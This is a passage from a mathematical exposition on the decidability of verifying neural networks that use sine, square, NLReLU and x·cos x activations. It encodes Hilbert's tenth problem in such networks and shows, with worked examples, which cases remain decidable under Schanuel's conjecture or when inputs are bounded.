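2. Let k be the point with whole-number coordinates nearest to x. If a number lies at distance d from the nearest whole number, its squared sine sin²(πx) is at least 4d². The distance from x to k is therefore at most √(3/(4G)), which is less than 0.09/M.
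3. Between x and k the slope of P is at most M, so P changes by less than 0.09. This makes P(k) less than 0.96 in size.
4. P(k) is a whole number, so it must be 0, and k is a solution.

If P = 0 has a whole-number solution, L equals −2 at that solution. If it has none, L is greater than 1 everywhere. No borderline cases remain, but deciding which of the two holds is still as hard as Hilbert's tenth problem.

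Allowing a small error in the output therefore does not by itself restore decidability when the inputs are unbounded. Suppose an algorithm may give either answer when the lowest value of L lies between −1 and 1. The lowest value never falls in that range, so the algorithm would still have to be right about every equation. A larger tolerance does not help either, because multiplying L by 1,000 widens the gap by the same factor.

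A search through the rational points can still confirm the yes-instances. Ratschan proves a more general result for formulas with sine, mixed quantifiers and even unknown functions, provided that the formulas remain true under suitable small changes. The no-instances are difficult because no finite search can cover an unbounded domain.

As in every undecidable family of such queries, there are some queries whose answer is no but for which a given system of axioms cannot prove it. Poonen observes that one can, in principle, compute a specific example of such a query from the axioms.

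### From many variables to one

L has one variable for each unknown in the equation. A single real variable is enough, because one can replace the n variables by n functions of x whose values together come arbitrarily close to every point in n-dimensional space. Richardson used a complicated collection of such functions. Denef and Lipshitz later found a simpler one, which Poonen adopts:

h(x) = (x · sin x, x · sin x³, x · sin x⁵, …, x · sin x²ⁿ⁻¹).

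Suppose n = 2 and we want h(x) to be close to the point (2, −3). At x ≈ 62.8637, the value of x · sin x is 2. Moving x by 0.00053 changes x³ by 2π, so sin x³ takes every value from −1 to 1. Somewhere in this interval, x · sin x³ equals −3. At that point x · sin x has changed by at most about 0.033, so h(x) is close to (2, −3).

Larger values of x give better approximations. Near a large x, sin(x³) completes a cycle over a distance of about 2π/(3x²), while x · sin x has a slope of at most x + 1, so the error is roughly 2π/(3x), which tends to 0 as x grows.

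The exponents increase by 2 so that the same reasoning works for each further coordinate. For the third coordinate, sin x⁵ must complete a cycle while x · sin x³ barely changes. The slope of x · sin x³ is at most about 3x³, and a cycle of sin x⁵ is about 2π/(5x⁴) long, so the error is again proportional to 1/x.

Substituting the coordinates of h(x) into L gives a function F(x). Because L is continuous, if it is negative at some point, it is negative in a small region around that point. The curve h enters this region, so F is also negative somewhere. If L is greater than 1 everywhere, so is F. No algorithm can decide which of the two cases holds.

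This step depends on the strict inequality. The curve h comes arbitrarily close to every point but may miss the exact solutions of P = 0, so an equation that holds only at those points could have no solutions on the curve. With a strict inequality, the values are negative throughout a whole region, and the curve must pass through it.

The same function also shows that no algorithm can decide whether a function of one variable has a root. At points whose coordinates all lie halfway between whole numbers, every squared sine equals 1, so L is large and positive. If L is negative somewhere, then F takes both negative and positive values, so it must be 0 somewhere in between. Otherwise F stays above 1 and has no root.

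### Removing the ingredients

After 1970, the proof could start from polynomial equations, which made 2ˣ unnecessary, so eˣ and ln 2 could be dropped. Caviness made this reduction for the question of whether an expression ever takes a negative value, and Paul Wang showed in 1974 that whether an expression has a root is also undecidable for the smaller class.

Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, also restricted how the functions may be nested.

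| Result | Building blocks | Ways to combine them |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson, 1968 | 1, ln 2, π, x, sin x, eˣ | addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition |
| Caviness, 1970, and Wang, 1974 | 1, π, x, sin x | the same |
| Laczkovich, 2003 | 1, x, sin xⁿ, sin(x · sin xⁿ) for n = 1, 2, 3, … | addition, subtraction, multiplication |

The functions in the last row come from the step that reduces several variables to one, which replaces each variable by a function of the form x · sin xⁿ. The sine of a variable then becomes sin(x · sin xⁿ). Laczkovich found a version of the argument that works with sin xᵢ instead of sin(πxᵢ), so the constant π is unnecessary.

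Laczkovich's 2025 article considers functions without nested sines. If x may appear only inside sine and cosine, the functions are sums and products of whole numbers, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ. An algorithm can decide whether such a function is positive for some x.

To see why, we can write the function as a polynomial in the sines and cosines and treat each pair (sin xⁿ, cos xⁿ) as a point on a circle. As x runs through the whole numbers, these points together come arbitrarily close to every combination of points on the circles. The function therefore has a positive value exactly when the polynomial is positive for some combination, and Tarski's method can decide whether such a combination exists.

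Roots are more difficult because they require exact equality. For instance, 2 + cos x + cos x² is 0 only if both cosines equal −1. Then x = (2k + 1)π and x² = (2m + 1)π for some whole numbers k and m, and it follows that

π = (2m + 1)/(2k + 1)².

This is impossible because π is irrational, so there is no root. An algorithm for all functions of this kind needs many such facts, and Laczkovich derives them from Schanuel's conjecture. If the conjecture holds, the question about roots is decidable for these functions.

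If x may also appear outside the sines and cosines, Schanuel's conjecture still yields an algorithm for roots in a given bounded interval with rational endpoints. For the whole real line, it does not seem to be enough. Laczkovich gives the example

(x² + 1)(2 + cos x + cos x²) − 1

and asks whether it has a negative value. The sum in the second pair of brackets comes arbitrarily close to 0, but it would have to be smaller than 1/(x² + 1). Settling such questions in general probably requires very strong results about how well fractions can approximate numbers such as π. The factor x² + 1 has the same effect here as G in the inequality proof, since it magnifies small values more strongly as x grows.

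### Two ingredients

All these undecidability proofs combine a copy of the whole numbers with multiplication of quantities that have no upper limit.

| Proof | Where the whole numbers come from | Where unbounded multiplication is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step sentence | the condition sin(p · x) = 0 | the product p · x, and the powers and products in P |
| Strict inequality | the points where every sin²(πxᵢ) is 0 | the polynomial P², and the growing factor G |
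| One variable | the same points, which h(x) approaches | the factor x in x · sin xⁿ, and the powers xⁿ |
| Laczkovich's reduction | the evenly spaced zeros of sine, with x · sin xⁿ as its argument | products of powers of x with sines |

Without a way to define the whole numbers, real-number multiplication stays within Tarski's decidable language. Statements about the whole numbers that use only addition and comparisons are also decidable. Encoding Hilbert's tenth problem requires both the whole numbers and products such as x · y, where neither factor is bounded.

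The two ingredients also settle a variant of Tarski's question about the exponential. Over the complex numbers, eᶻ is periodic and equals 1 at every whole-number multiple of 2πi. Poonen describes how Andrew Adler used this to define first the rational numbers and then the whole numbers. The rational numbers are the quotients of two such multiples, with a non-zero denominator. A rational number x is whole exactly when e^(zx) is rational for some z with eᶻ = 2, because 2ˣ is irrational for every other rational x. Laczkovich's 2003 article proves that the existential sentences of this language are undecidable. The real exponential has no period, so this argument does not apply to sigmoid and tanh.

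A sine neuron's zeros mark evenly spaced points on an unbounded input range, which can represent the whole numbers, but the weighted sums around it multiply variables only by fixed numbers, not by each other. Applying Richardson's theorem to networks therefore requires getting unbounded products of variables from another activation function, from special layers or from the query itself.

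## Feed-forward networks whose verification is undecidable

Verification is undecidable for feed-forward networks that combine sine neurons with neurons that can express unbounded products, such as squares. It is also undecidable for networks whose only activation function is x · cos x, which researchers have used in some layers of image classifiers. The proofs below turn any whole-number equation into a network with one hidden layer. Some permitted input to this network gives a permitted output exactly when the equation has a solution, so an algorithm that could verify all these networks would solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

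As before, all weights and biases are fixed rational numbers, unlike in Hankala and colleagues' undecidability result for training with sine. The conditions on inputs and outputs are linear and may include equations, since an equation combines two inequalities. The inputs have no size limit. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, also requires every output neuron to apply an activation function. The networks below can meet this requirement because their output conditions apply directly to the neurons' results.

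Bournez and colleagues list known lower bounds for exact verification, grouped by activation function. The list includes neither sine nor x · cos x. The proofs are short enough to check by hand.

### Sine and squares

Take the equation x² − 2y² = 1 with y ≥ 1. Its smallest positive solution is x = 3, y = 2.

The network has three inputs, u, v and p, which stand for πx, πy and π. This scaling lets the sine neurons take u and v directly, so no product p · x is needed inside the sine. Multiplying the equation by π² turns it into u² − 2v² = p².

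The input conditions are 3 ≤ p ≤ 4 and v ≥ p. The hidden layer has six neurons:

| Neurons | Output condition | Check for u = 3π, v = 2π, p = π |
|---|---|---|
| sin p | sin p = 0 | sin π = 0 |
| sin u | sin u = 0 | sin 3π = 0 |
| sin v | sin v = 0 | sin 2π = 0 |
| u², v², p² | u² − 2v² − p² = 0 | 9π² − 8π² − π² = 0 |

The conditions on p leave only p = π. The sine neurons then restrict u and v to integer multiples of π, and the square neurons impose the equation. A real solution that is not an integer solution fails the sine condition. For example, x = √3 and y = 1 satisfy the equation, but sin(π√3) is about −0.746, not 0.

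The same method works for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients:

1. Add the input p as above, and add an input u with the condition sin u = 0 for each unknown.
2. Break the equation into single additions and multiplications, with a new input for each intermediate result.
3. Write each addition as a linear condition on the inputs. A constant such as 5 becomes 5p.
4. Write each multiplication z = x · y as u · v = w · p, where u, v and w stand for πx, πy and πz. Both sides equal π² times a whole number.

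The identity xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2 turns the condition in step 4 into

(u + v)² − u² − v² = (w + p)² − w² − p²,

which is linear in the outputs of six square neurons. The resulting query is satisfiable exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. All weights into the neurons are 0 or 1, and all biases are 0.

Neurons with any other non-linear polynomial as their activation function can replace the square neurons. If the query may contain products, as version 2.0 of the query language VNN-LIB permits, sine neurons alone are enough to make verification undecidable. The network then computes only sin p, sin u and sin v, and the query contains the condition u² − 2v² = p².

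### One network, one input

The construction can use the same network for every question. Let P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) be the polynomial that encodes whether program number a halts. The network has an input u₀ for the first variable. Its weights are fixed, and only the input condition u₀ = a · p depends on the program. No algorithm can answer all queries about this one network.

Deeper networks need only one real input and one strict inequality. Laczkovich's version of Richardson's theorem uses functions built from x, sin xⁿ and sin(x · sin xⁿ) by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Sine and square neurons can compute all of these in several layers, because squares provide products and can also carry a value forward unchanged:

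x = ((x + 1)² − x² − 1)/2.

So no algorithm can decide, for every one-input network of this kind, whether the output is ever below 0. The query contains no exact equation, but the input can still be any real number.

### Sine and NLReLU

Products can also come from logarithms. Write t for NLReLU, so that t(x) = ln(1 + ReLU(x)). If a, b and c are at least 0, then

t(c) = t(a) + t(b) exactly when 1 + c = (1 + a)(1 + b),

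because the logarithm turns products into sums and never takes the same value twice. For a number u that is at least 1, a neuron with weight 1 and bias −1 computes t(u − 1) = ln u. The condition u · v = w · p therefore becomes

t(u − 1) + t(v − 1) = t(w − 1) + t(p − 1),

which is again linear in the outputs.

All factors must now be positive. This loses no generality, because every integer is the difference of two positive integers. We can replace each unknown with such a difference, multiply out, and move all terms with a minus sign to the other side. This avoids the separate cases for negative factors and zero in Isac and colleagues' construction.

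The earlier example becomes x² = 2y² + 1. Besides p, u and v, the network receives inputs s and r, which stand for πx² and πy². Every input must be at least 1, and p must lie between 3 and 4. The other conditions are

- sin p = 0, sin u = 0 and sin v = 0,
- s = 2r + p, which expresses the equation,
- 2t(u − 1) = t(s − 1) + t(p − 1), which means u² = s · p,
- 2t(v − 1) = t(r − 1) + t(p − 1), which means v² = r · p.

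The solution x = 3, y = 2 gives u = 3π, v = 2π, s = 9π and r = 4π. The linear condition holds because 9π = 8π + π. Both sides of the third line equal ln(9π²), and both sides of the last line equal ln(4π²).

*Decidability Bounds for Presburger Arithmetic Extended by Sine* (Blanchard and Hieronymi, 2022) gives a closely related proof. It shows that no algorithm can decide all existential sentences whose variables range over the whole numbers and which may use addition, comparisons and the logarithm. The proof replaces each product of unknowns with a sum of logarithms. Its variables are whole numbers by definition, whereas the network's inputs are real numbers that the sine neurons restrict to multiples of π.

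Sigmoid cannot simply replace NLReLU. The earlier construction with sigmoid neurons expresses products only for factors in a fixed range, and it represents a large number as a quotient of two small ones, whereas a sine neuron must receive the large number itself. These proofs therefore leave open whether verification is undecidable for networks that combine sine with sigmoid.

### A single activation function: x · cos x

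The function g(x) = x · cos x supplies both the whole numbers and the products. *Growing Cosine Unit* (Noel, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as an activation function for image classifiers. g(x) is 0 at x = 0 and at x = π/2 + kπ for every whole number k.

The construction has four parts:

1. **Define π/2.** Require 1 ≤ q ≤ 2 and g(q) = 0. The only zero of g in this range is π/2, so q = π/2.
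2. **Define the positive multiples of 2π.** Require n ≥ 1 and g(n/2 + q) = 0. Since n/2 + q is positive, it must equal π/2 + kπ for some whole number k, and therefore n = 2πk with k ≥ 1.
3. **Multiply by a cosine.** Adding n to x does not change the cosine, so

   g(x + n) − g(x) = (x + n) · cos x − x · cos x = n · cos x.

4. **Multiply whole numbers.** Let n = 2πk, m = 2πj and w = 2πl be three multiples from part 2. Require that some real number x satisfies n · cos x = 2π and w · cos x = m. The first equation gives cos x = 1/k, and the other then gives l/k = j, which means l = j · k.

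A suitable x exists for every k ≥ 1, because 1/k lies between 0 and 1. The conditions in part 4 therefore hold for some x exactly when l = j · k.

As written, these conditions compare outputs with the inputs m and q. A further property of g avoids this. At every multiple of 2π the cosine is 1, so g(m) = m and g(4q) = g(2π) = 2π. Neurons can therefore copy these values to the output, and the conditions become

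g(x + n) − g(x) = g(4q) and g(x + w) − g(x) = g(m).

Additions are linear conditions on the inputs, as before. Verification is thus undecidable for networks with one hidden layer in which every neuron applies g.

For the solution (3, 2) of x² = 2y² + 1, the network has to check that 2 · 2 = 4 and 3 · 3 = 9. Each product has its own auxiliary input.

| Product | x | n and m | w | g(x) | g(x + n) − g(x) | g(x + w) − g(x) |
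|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · 2 = 4 | π/3 | 4π | 8π | π/6 | 13π/6 − π/6 = 2π | 25π/6 − π/6 = 4π |
| 3 · 3 = 9 | 1.2310… | 6π | 18π | 0.4103… | 6.6935… − 0.4103… = 2π | 19.2599… − 0.4103… = 6π |

The remaining linear condition requires the larger w to equal twice the smaller one plus 4q, and indeed 18π = 16π + 2π.

The growing factor x is essential here. If we replace g with sine, the difference sin(x + n) − sin x is 0 for every multiple n of 2π, so part 3 produces no multiplication.

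### Why anyone would train with it

Noel and colleagues chose g because of its zeros, which the undecidability proof also uses. A neuron with a strictly increasing activation function, such as sigmoid, can only separate its inputs along a single straight boundary, so it cannot learn XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The sign of g alternates between parallel strips of the input space, and in their experiment a single neuron with g learned XOR.

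A neuron with the activation function z − z³/2 also learned XOR. This function has three zeros and is a polynomial, so Tarski's method can decide verification for networks that use it. Learning XOR therefore does not require an activation function that makes verification undecidable.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, networks with g in the convolutional layers reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for ReLU. Noel and colleagues kept ReLU in the other layers because g takes longer to compute. *Evaluating CNN with Oscillatory Activation Function* (2022) compares g with ReLU and two other functions in AlexNet, an older image network. Neither paper is about verification.

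Verification is also undecidable for networks that can use both g and ReLU, since allowing more activation functions can only add queries. The same holds for any set of activation functions that contains sine and either the square function or NLReLU.

### What the proofs rule out

The proofs show that no single algorithm can answer every query about these networks correctly. A search through the whole numbers can still confirm every satisfiable query, even though the one-layer constructions use exact equalities, so the difficulty is in confirming that safe networks are safe.

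If ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, proves only true statements about whole numbers, Poonen's argument yields a specific unsolvable equation that ZFC cannot prove unsolvable. The sine-and-square construction turns this equation into a safe network that ZFC cannot prove safe.

These results do not show that a given trained network is impossible to verify. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduces GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method included in α,β-CROWN. Its test cases include networks with sine activations, as well as LSTMs and vision transformers, which multiply computed values by each other. To speed up the search, GenBaB precomputes good points for splitting each nonlinear function and stores them in a table.

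### Are the networks contrived?

One can object that the undecidable cases may all come from networks nobody would use, since nobody trains a network to encode a whole-number equation. The constructions use only hand-chosen weights, and most require exact equalities. They also allow inputs of any size, whereas image pixels have values in a fixed range.

The objection is reasonable, but the ingredients are less unusual than it implies. The weights in the sine-and-square network are only 0 and 1, and the one-input version needs no exact equality. Researchers also use periodic activation functions for good reasons. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies networks that add several numbers and output the remainder after division by a fixed number. Two sine neurons can do this exactly for any fixed number of summands, while a ReLU network needs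 neurons in proportion to the number of summands. In the paper's experiments, the sine networks also generalised better than ReLU networks. Useful sine networks can thus have an exact arithmetical structure, although modular addition is far simpler than solving arbitrary equations.

Trained networks may still form an easier class. However, proving that verification is decidable for them would require a precise property that training reliably produces and that excludes the undecidable encodings. An algorithm cannot use the mere fact that a network was trained, and nobody has characterised a suitable class. Wurm makes a similar distinction for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. The general detection problem is harder than NP unless certain complexity classes coincide, but some instances may still be easy.

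One can test a version of the objection on ReLU networks, where the question is how quickly verification can be done rather than whether it is decidable. If the hard networks depended on perfectly coordinated weights, small random changes should make them easy to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias. The original weights lie between −1 and 1.

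The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. It translates them into networks with one hidden layer. For a formula with m clauses, the network's highest output is at least m/60 above or below the threshold in the query. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it usually stays below this margin, so the answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average for the noisy versions of every network would therefore yield fast randomised algorithms for all problems in NP, which most complexity theorists consider impossible.

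The paper does not conclude that typical trained networks are hard to verify. It names properties that might still permit fast algorithms, such as a fixed number of inputs, a limited number of neurons whose state the bounds do not determine, and safety margins that result from training. Fixing the number of inputs would not make verification decidable for networks with sine and squares, because the problem is undecidable even with one input.

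The noise argument does not apply to the sine constructions. If the weight in front of u changes from 1 to 1.0005, the zeros of the sine neuron move from kπ to kπ/1.0005. The shift is negligible for small k, but at k = 1,000 it is about half the distance between neighbouring zeros. With different errors in different neurons, the network no longer encodes the intended equation. The ReLU result therefore does not establish whether undecidability survives random noise in the weights.

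## When sine networks remain decidable: no multiplication, or bounded inputs

The networks with undecidable verification multiply unbounded quantities using squares, logarithms or the factor x in x · cos x. A plain network of sine and ReLU neurons, with rational weights and linear conditions, cannot multiply them this way, so Richardson's theorem does not apply. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, an algorithm can verify all such plain networks, even when their inputs are unbounded. The conjecture also implies that an algorithm exists for networks that multiply, if their inputs lie in a bounded box.

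### Splitting numbers into half-turns and remainders

Every real number x equals πn + r for exactly one whole number n and one remainder r with 0 ≤ r < π. The remainder and the parity of n determine the sine:

sin(πn + r) = (−1)ⁿ · sin r.

To decide a query about a network of sine and ReLU neurons, we first choose a state for each ReLU neuron. This leaves linear equations and inequalities, plus one equation a = sin z for each sine neuron. We then split every input and every argument z as above. The outputs a are already bounded, so they don't need splitting.

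Multiplying a linear inequality by a common denominator makes all its coefficients whole numbers. After the splitting it has the form

πN + R ≤ 0,

where N adds up whole-number multiples of the n's, and R collects the remainders, the sine outputs and the constants. R always lies between −C and C for some number C that one can compute from the coefficients. There are three cases:

- If πN is below −C, the inequality holds for all remainders.
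- If πN is above C, it fails for all remainders.
- For each of the finitely many N in between, it becomes R ≤ −πN, a condition on bounded quantities only.

The query is satisfiable exactly when one of finitely many combinations of cases is possible, and checking each combination involves two questions. The first is whether there are whole numbers n with the required parities and the required values or bounds for each N, which is decidable because it is linear arithmetic over the whole numbers. The second is whether there are remainders between 0 and π that satisfy certain linear conditions involving their sines. This uses only half a period of sine and is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. The two questions share no variables, so an algorithm can answer them independently.

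Multiplication would destroy this separation between whole numbers and remainders, because the product (πn + r)(πm + s) contains the term πn · s, in which the unbounded whole number n multiplies the remainder s.

### A network with two sine neurons

Suppose a network has inputs x and y and outputs sin x and sin y. The inputs must satisfy 3 ≤ 2x − 4y ≤ 4, which defines an infinitely long strip. The question is whether both outputs can lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

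With x = πn + r and y = πm + s, the input condition becomes

3 − πN ≤ 2r − 4s ≤ 4 − πN, where N = 2n − 4m.

Because 2r − 4s lies between −4π and 2π, N must be one of −1, 0, …, 5. The output condition forces r and s to be within about 0.1 of 0 or π, so 2r − 4s must lie in one of four ranges: from −12.57 to −11.96, from −6.49 to −5.88, from −0.41 to 0.21, or from 5.68 to 6.29.

| N | 2r − 4s must lie between | Do such remainders exist? | Does 2n − 4m = N have a solution? |
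|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.14 and 7.14 | yes | no |
| 0 | 3 and 4 | no | yes |
| 1 | −0.14 and 0.86 | yes | no |
| 2 | −3.28 and −2.28 | no | yes |
| 3 | −6.42 and −5.42 | yes | no |
| 4 | −9.57 and −8.57 | no | yes |
| 5 | −12.71 and −11.71 | yes | no |

No row contains "yes" twice because 2n − 4m is always even, so the query is unsatisfiable. If the input condition contained 2x − 3y instead, the inputs x = 2π and y = π would satisfy the query.

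Two decimal places are enough to settle every question about remainders in this example. Schanuel's conjecture matters for borderline cases, where an expression with sines might equal a bound exactly.

### Real inputs and whole-number inputs

Blanchard and Hieronymi use full turns in the splitting argument, so parity doesn't matter. They prove that if Schanuel's conjecture holds, an algorithm can decide every sentence about the real numbers that uses only order, addition and sine. They did not find this result in the literature but assume specialists knew it. The result covers all verification queries about sine and ReLU networks with rational weights, as well as properties with mixed quantifiers, such as "every number between 0 and 1 is an output".

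Their two main theorems use the same symbols, but the variables range over the whole numbers only.

| Variables | Quantifiers | Is there a decision algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| real numbers | any | yes, if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| whole numbers | only "there exist" | yes, if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| whole numbers | four alternating blocks, starting with "there exist", of 3,388 variables each | no |

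The middle row applies to sine and ReLU networks whose inputs are whole numbers, such as dates or counts. The proof first removes the equations between sines, using the conjecture to show that they hold only for reasons that linear arithmetic can express. After further steps, only strict inequalities between sums of sines and constants remain. The remainders of the whole numbers after division by 2π come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 2π, so if real numbers satisfy the strict inequalities, some whole numbers do too. For example, sin x > 0.999 has real solutions, so it also has whole-number solutions, and the smallest positive one is 33.

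The theorem for real variables allows any mixture of quantifiers because only very regular sets can be defined using sine and linear arithmetic. Walsberg (2020), in *Generalizing a theorem of Bès and Choffrut*, describes each set as a finite union of patterns. Each pattern repeats a bounded shape at positions definable in linear whole-number arithmetic, with the period of sine as the unit. The zeros of sine, for example, repeat a single point.

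In a bounded interval, every set of real numbers definable with sine and linear arithmetic consists of finitely many points and intervals. Logicians call a language with this property locally o-minimal. Sine and linear arithmetic therefore cannot define multiplication of real numbers. If they could, they could also define the set of numbers 1/(πn) for integers n ≥ 1, which has infinitely many isolated points between 0 and 1.

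### Two periods with no common multiple

The splitting argument needs one period for all the sine neurons, which rational weights guarantee. For example, sin(x/2) and sin(x/3) both repeat after 12π. But sin x has period 2π and sin(πx) has period 2, and these have no common multiple because π is irrational. One would have to write the same input both as 2πm + r and as 2k + s, where the whole numbers m and k satisfy a condition such as "2πm − 2k is between −2π and 2". Linear whole-number arithmetic cannot express that condition.

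Hieronymi and Tychonievich (2012), in *Interpreting the projective hierarchy in expansions of the real line*, prove that multiplication of all real numbers becomes definable once the whole numbers are added to order, addition and sine. The same kind of result holds without sine, using only order, addition, the whole numbers and multiplication by one fixed number α, if α is irrational and not a root of a quadratic equation with rational coefficients. The cube root of 2 is such a number. Besides giving networks a finite description, the assumption of rational weights is therefore essential here.

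These definitions of multiplication mix quantifiers, whereas verification queries are existential. A separate argument shows that such queries are undecidable too if sine occurs together with the whole numbers. It starts from the formula

sin α · sin β = (cos(α − β) − cos(α + β))/2.

To multiply two numbers between −1 and 1, name angles α and β whose sines are these numbers, and read off the product from two cosines. Cosine neurons are sine neurons shifted by π/2, with π defined as before. Rescaling extends this to factors in any fixed range. (Combined with the representation of real numbers as quotients of bounded ones, it also makes the verification of plain sine networks ∃R-hard.)

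The next step is to multiply whole numbers a and b of any size using only bounded products:

1. Subtract multiples of 2π from a and b to obtain remainders a − 2πm and b − 2πk between 0 and 2π.
2. Require whole numbers c, d, g and h such that c − 2πg lies between 0 and 2π, d − 2πh lies between −10 and 10, and

   (a − 2πm)(b − 2πk) = (c − 2πg) + 2π · (d − 2πh).

3. Multiply out. Each side is a whole number plus a whole-number multiple of π plus a whole-number multiple of π². Since π is transcendental, the corresponding terms must agree, and the terms without π give c = ab.

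Conversely, if c = ab, suitable values always exist. We can choose g so that c − 2πg lies in its range, then set h = −mk and d = g − ak − bm. The equation then holds, and this implies that d − 2πh is at most 2π in absolute value.

For a = 7 and b = 9, the remainders are 0.7168 and 2.7168, with m = k = 1, and their product is 1.9475. With c = 63, g = 10, d = −6 and h = −1, the right side is 0.1681 + 2π · 0.2832, which is also 1.9475.

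All brackets in the equation are bounded, so sine neurons can compute the products, and everything else is linear. This encodes Hilbert's tenth problem and makes verification undecidable in three situations:

- The network applies both sin x and sin(πx) to unbounded inputs.
- It combines sine with the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number and so lets a query require that a = floor(a).
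- It contains only sine and ReLU neurons, but some inputs are real and others must be whole numbers.

If Schanuel's conjecture holds, verification of sine and ReLU networks is decidable when the inputs are all real or all whole numbers, but not when a query may mix the two.

### Sine with sigmoid

The constructions with squares and logarithms left open whether verification is undecidable for networks that combine sine with sigmoid. Walsberg's theorem on sets with a repeating pattern does not cover this pair, because the inverse of sigmoid maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole real line. But a change of variables makes the problem easier.

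If we represent each number x by t = eˣ, sums become products. A sigmoid neuron outputs y = t/(1 + t), which lies between 0 and 1, so converting the output to eʸ requires the exponential only on that interval. For a sine neuron, we can divide t by a whole-number power of e^(2π) to get a quotient between 1 and e^(2π), which determines the sine. Every statement about sine, sigmoid and linear arithmetic therefore becomes a statement about real polynomials, the exponential and sine on bounded intervals, and the set of whole-number powers of e^(2π). The resulting language resembles those that Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti study, which include the integer powers of a fixed number.

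Walsberg reports a result of Miller and Speissegger that the definable sets in languages of this kind remain well behaved if the power function t^q is definable only for rational exponents q. Berarducci and Gallinaro recall a theorem of Wilkie's that every definable function built from polynomials and such bounded pieces is eventually 0 or grows like a constant times a rational power of its argument, so the condition holds here.

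Languages that are well-behaved in this sense cannot define the whole numbers together with their multiplication. Sine and sigmoid therefore give no direct way to encode Hilbert's tenth problem. But this does not provide a decision algorithm, so whether verification is decidable for this pair remains open.

### Sine networks that need no conjecture

Anai and Weispfenning (2001), in *Deciding Linear-Trigonometric Problems*, give an algorithm that works without Schanuel's conjecture if all sines have the same argument. This includes every ReLU network with a single sine neuron. The algorithm has three steps:

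1. Replace the sine by a new variable and eliminate all variables except the argument x by linear methods. Then put the sine back. The remaining conditions compare the curve sin x with straight lines.
2. Compute a distance s beyond which nothing new can happen. Outside the interval from −s to s, every sloping line has left the band between −1 and 1, and the comparisons with horizontal lines repeat.
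3. Sort the crossing points inside the interval and test the conditions at these points and between them.

Suppose we want to know whether 10 · sin x − ReLU(x) is positive for some x ≥ 9. This requires sin x > x/10, which is impossible for x ≥ 10 because x/10 is then at least 1. Between 9 and 10, sin x is at most 0.42 while x/10 is at least 0.9, so the answer is no.

Lindemann's theorem rules out exact ties when sorting the crossing points, except possibly at x = 0, which can be checked directly. The theorem implies that sin x is transcendental for every nonzero algebraic number x. Two lines with rational coefficients cross at a rational point, so the sine curve cannot pass through that point unless x = 0.

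Anai and Weispfenning also describe a reduction to Tarski's theorem for variables that occur only inside sines and cosines. The reduction replaces sin x and cos x with new variables s and c that satisfy s² + c² = 1. Addition formulas turn terms such as sin 3x or sin(x + y) into polynomials in these variables. Since the result is an ordinary polynomial formula, the later layers may contain ReLU or square neurons. Sine with squares is therefore decidable if every input enters the network only through its sine and cosine and no other condition restricts the input. The undecidable sine-and-square network doesn't meet this requirement because it uses the input u in both sin u and u².

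### Bounded inputs

If every input lies in a given interval, every neuron's value is bounded, because weighted sums of bounded quantities are bounded and ReLU, the square, NLReLU, sigmoid and x · cos x map bounded intervals to bounded intervals. Computing these bounds layer by layer gives a bound B on the absolute value of every sine's argument. Between −B and B, sine has at most 2B/π + 1 zeros, so it can represent only finitely many whole numbers.

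When sine is restricted to a bounded interval, the language remains o-minimal even with multiplication. Gabrielov's theorem establishes this for real polynomials together with the restricted sine. The language excludes sin(1/x), which has infinitely many zeros near x = 0, because that function applies sine to arbitrarily large arguments.

Whether the sine-and-square network for the earlier equation x² − 61y² = 1 with y ≥ 1 is safe depends on the bounds on its inputs. At the smallest positive solution, the input u = πx is about 5.549 billion, so the network is safe if inputs must lie between 0 and 5.5 billion but unsafe if they may go up to 5.6 billion. For any fixed bounds, one could in principle test all the whole numbers that the inputs can represent.

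For bounded inputs in general, decidability again depends on Schanuel's conjecture, now in its version for complex numbers. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) states the theorem and credits it to Macintyre and Wilkie. If the conjecture holds, for each whole number n an algorithm can decide every sentence about real polynomials, the exponential on the whole real line, and sine and cosine between 0 and n. *On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (2020) gives a version in which the exponential is restricted too.

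Blanchard and Hieronymi point out that Macintyre and Wilkie's 1996 article does not state the result for sine explicitly, and refer to Theorem 3.1 of Macintyre's later article *Turing meets Schanuel* (2016). Van den Dries had called a similar extension very plausible, without having checked it, in *comments from Lou van den Dries*, an e-mail posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics.

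A single restricted sine is enough for boxes of any size. Blanchard and Hieronymi use the interval from 0 to 4, which contains a half-turn. For a larger range, one splits each argument into a whole number of half-turns and a remainder, as before, and lists the finitely many possible values of that number.

The theorem covers networks that combine any of the activation functions ReLU, square, sigmoid, tanh, NLReLU, sine and x · cos x, as long as the inputs are bounded. It also covers unbounded inputs if the arguments of the sines are bounded. For example, if the first layer applies tanh to every input and passes on only the results, all later sines receive bounded arguments.

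The number of turns can still be enormous. If an input up to 2 passes through ten square neurons in a row, the result can reach 2¹⁰²⁴, and a sine neuron applied to it has more than 10³⁰⁷ zeros. This doesn't affect decidability, but a method that lists the half-turns one by one would never finish in practice.

### The verdicts compared

The networks in every row of the table may also contain ReLU neurons. Weights are rational, conditions are linear and all inputs are real numbers. "If SC" means that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

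| Activation functions | Whole numbers definable? | Unbounded multiplication? | Unbounded inputs | Bounded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | no | decidable | decidable |
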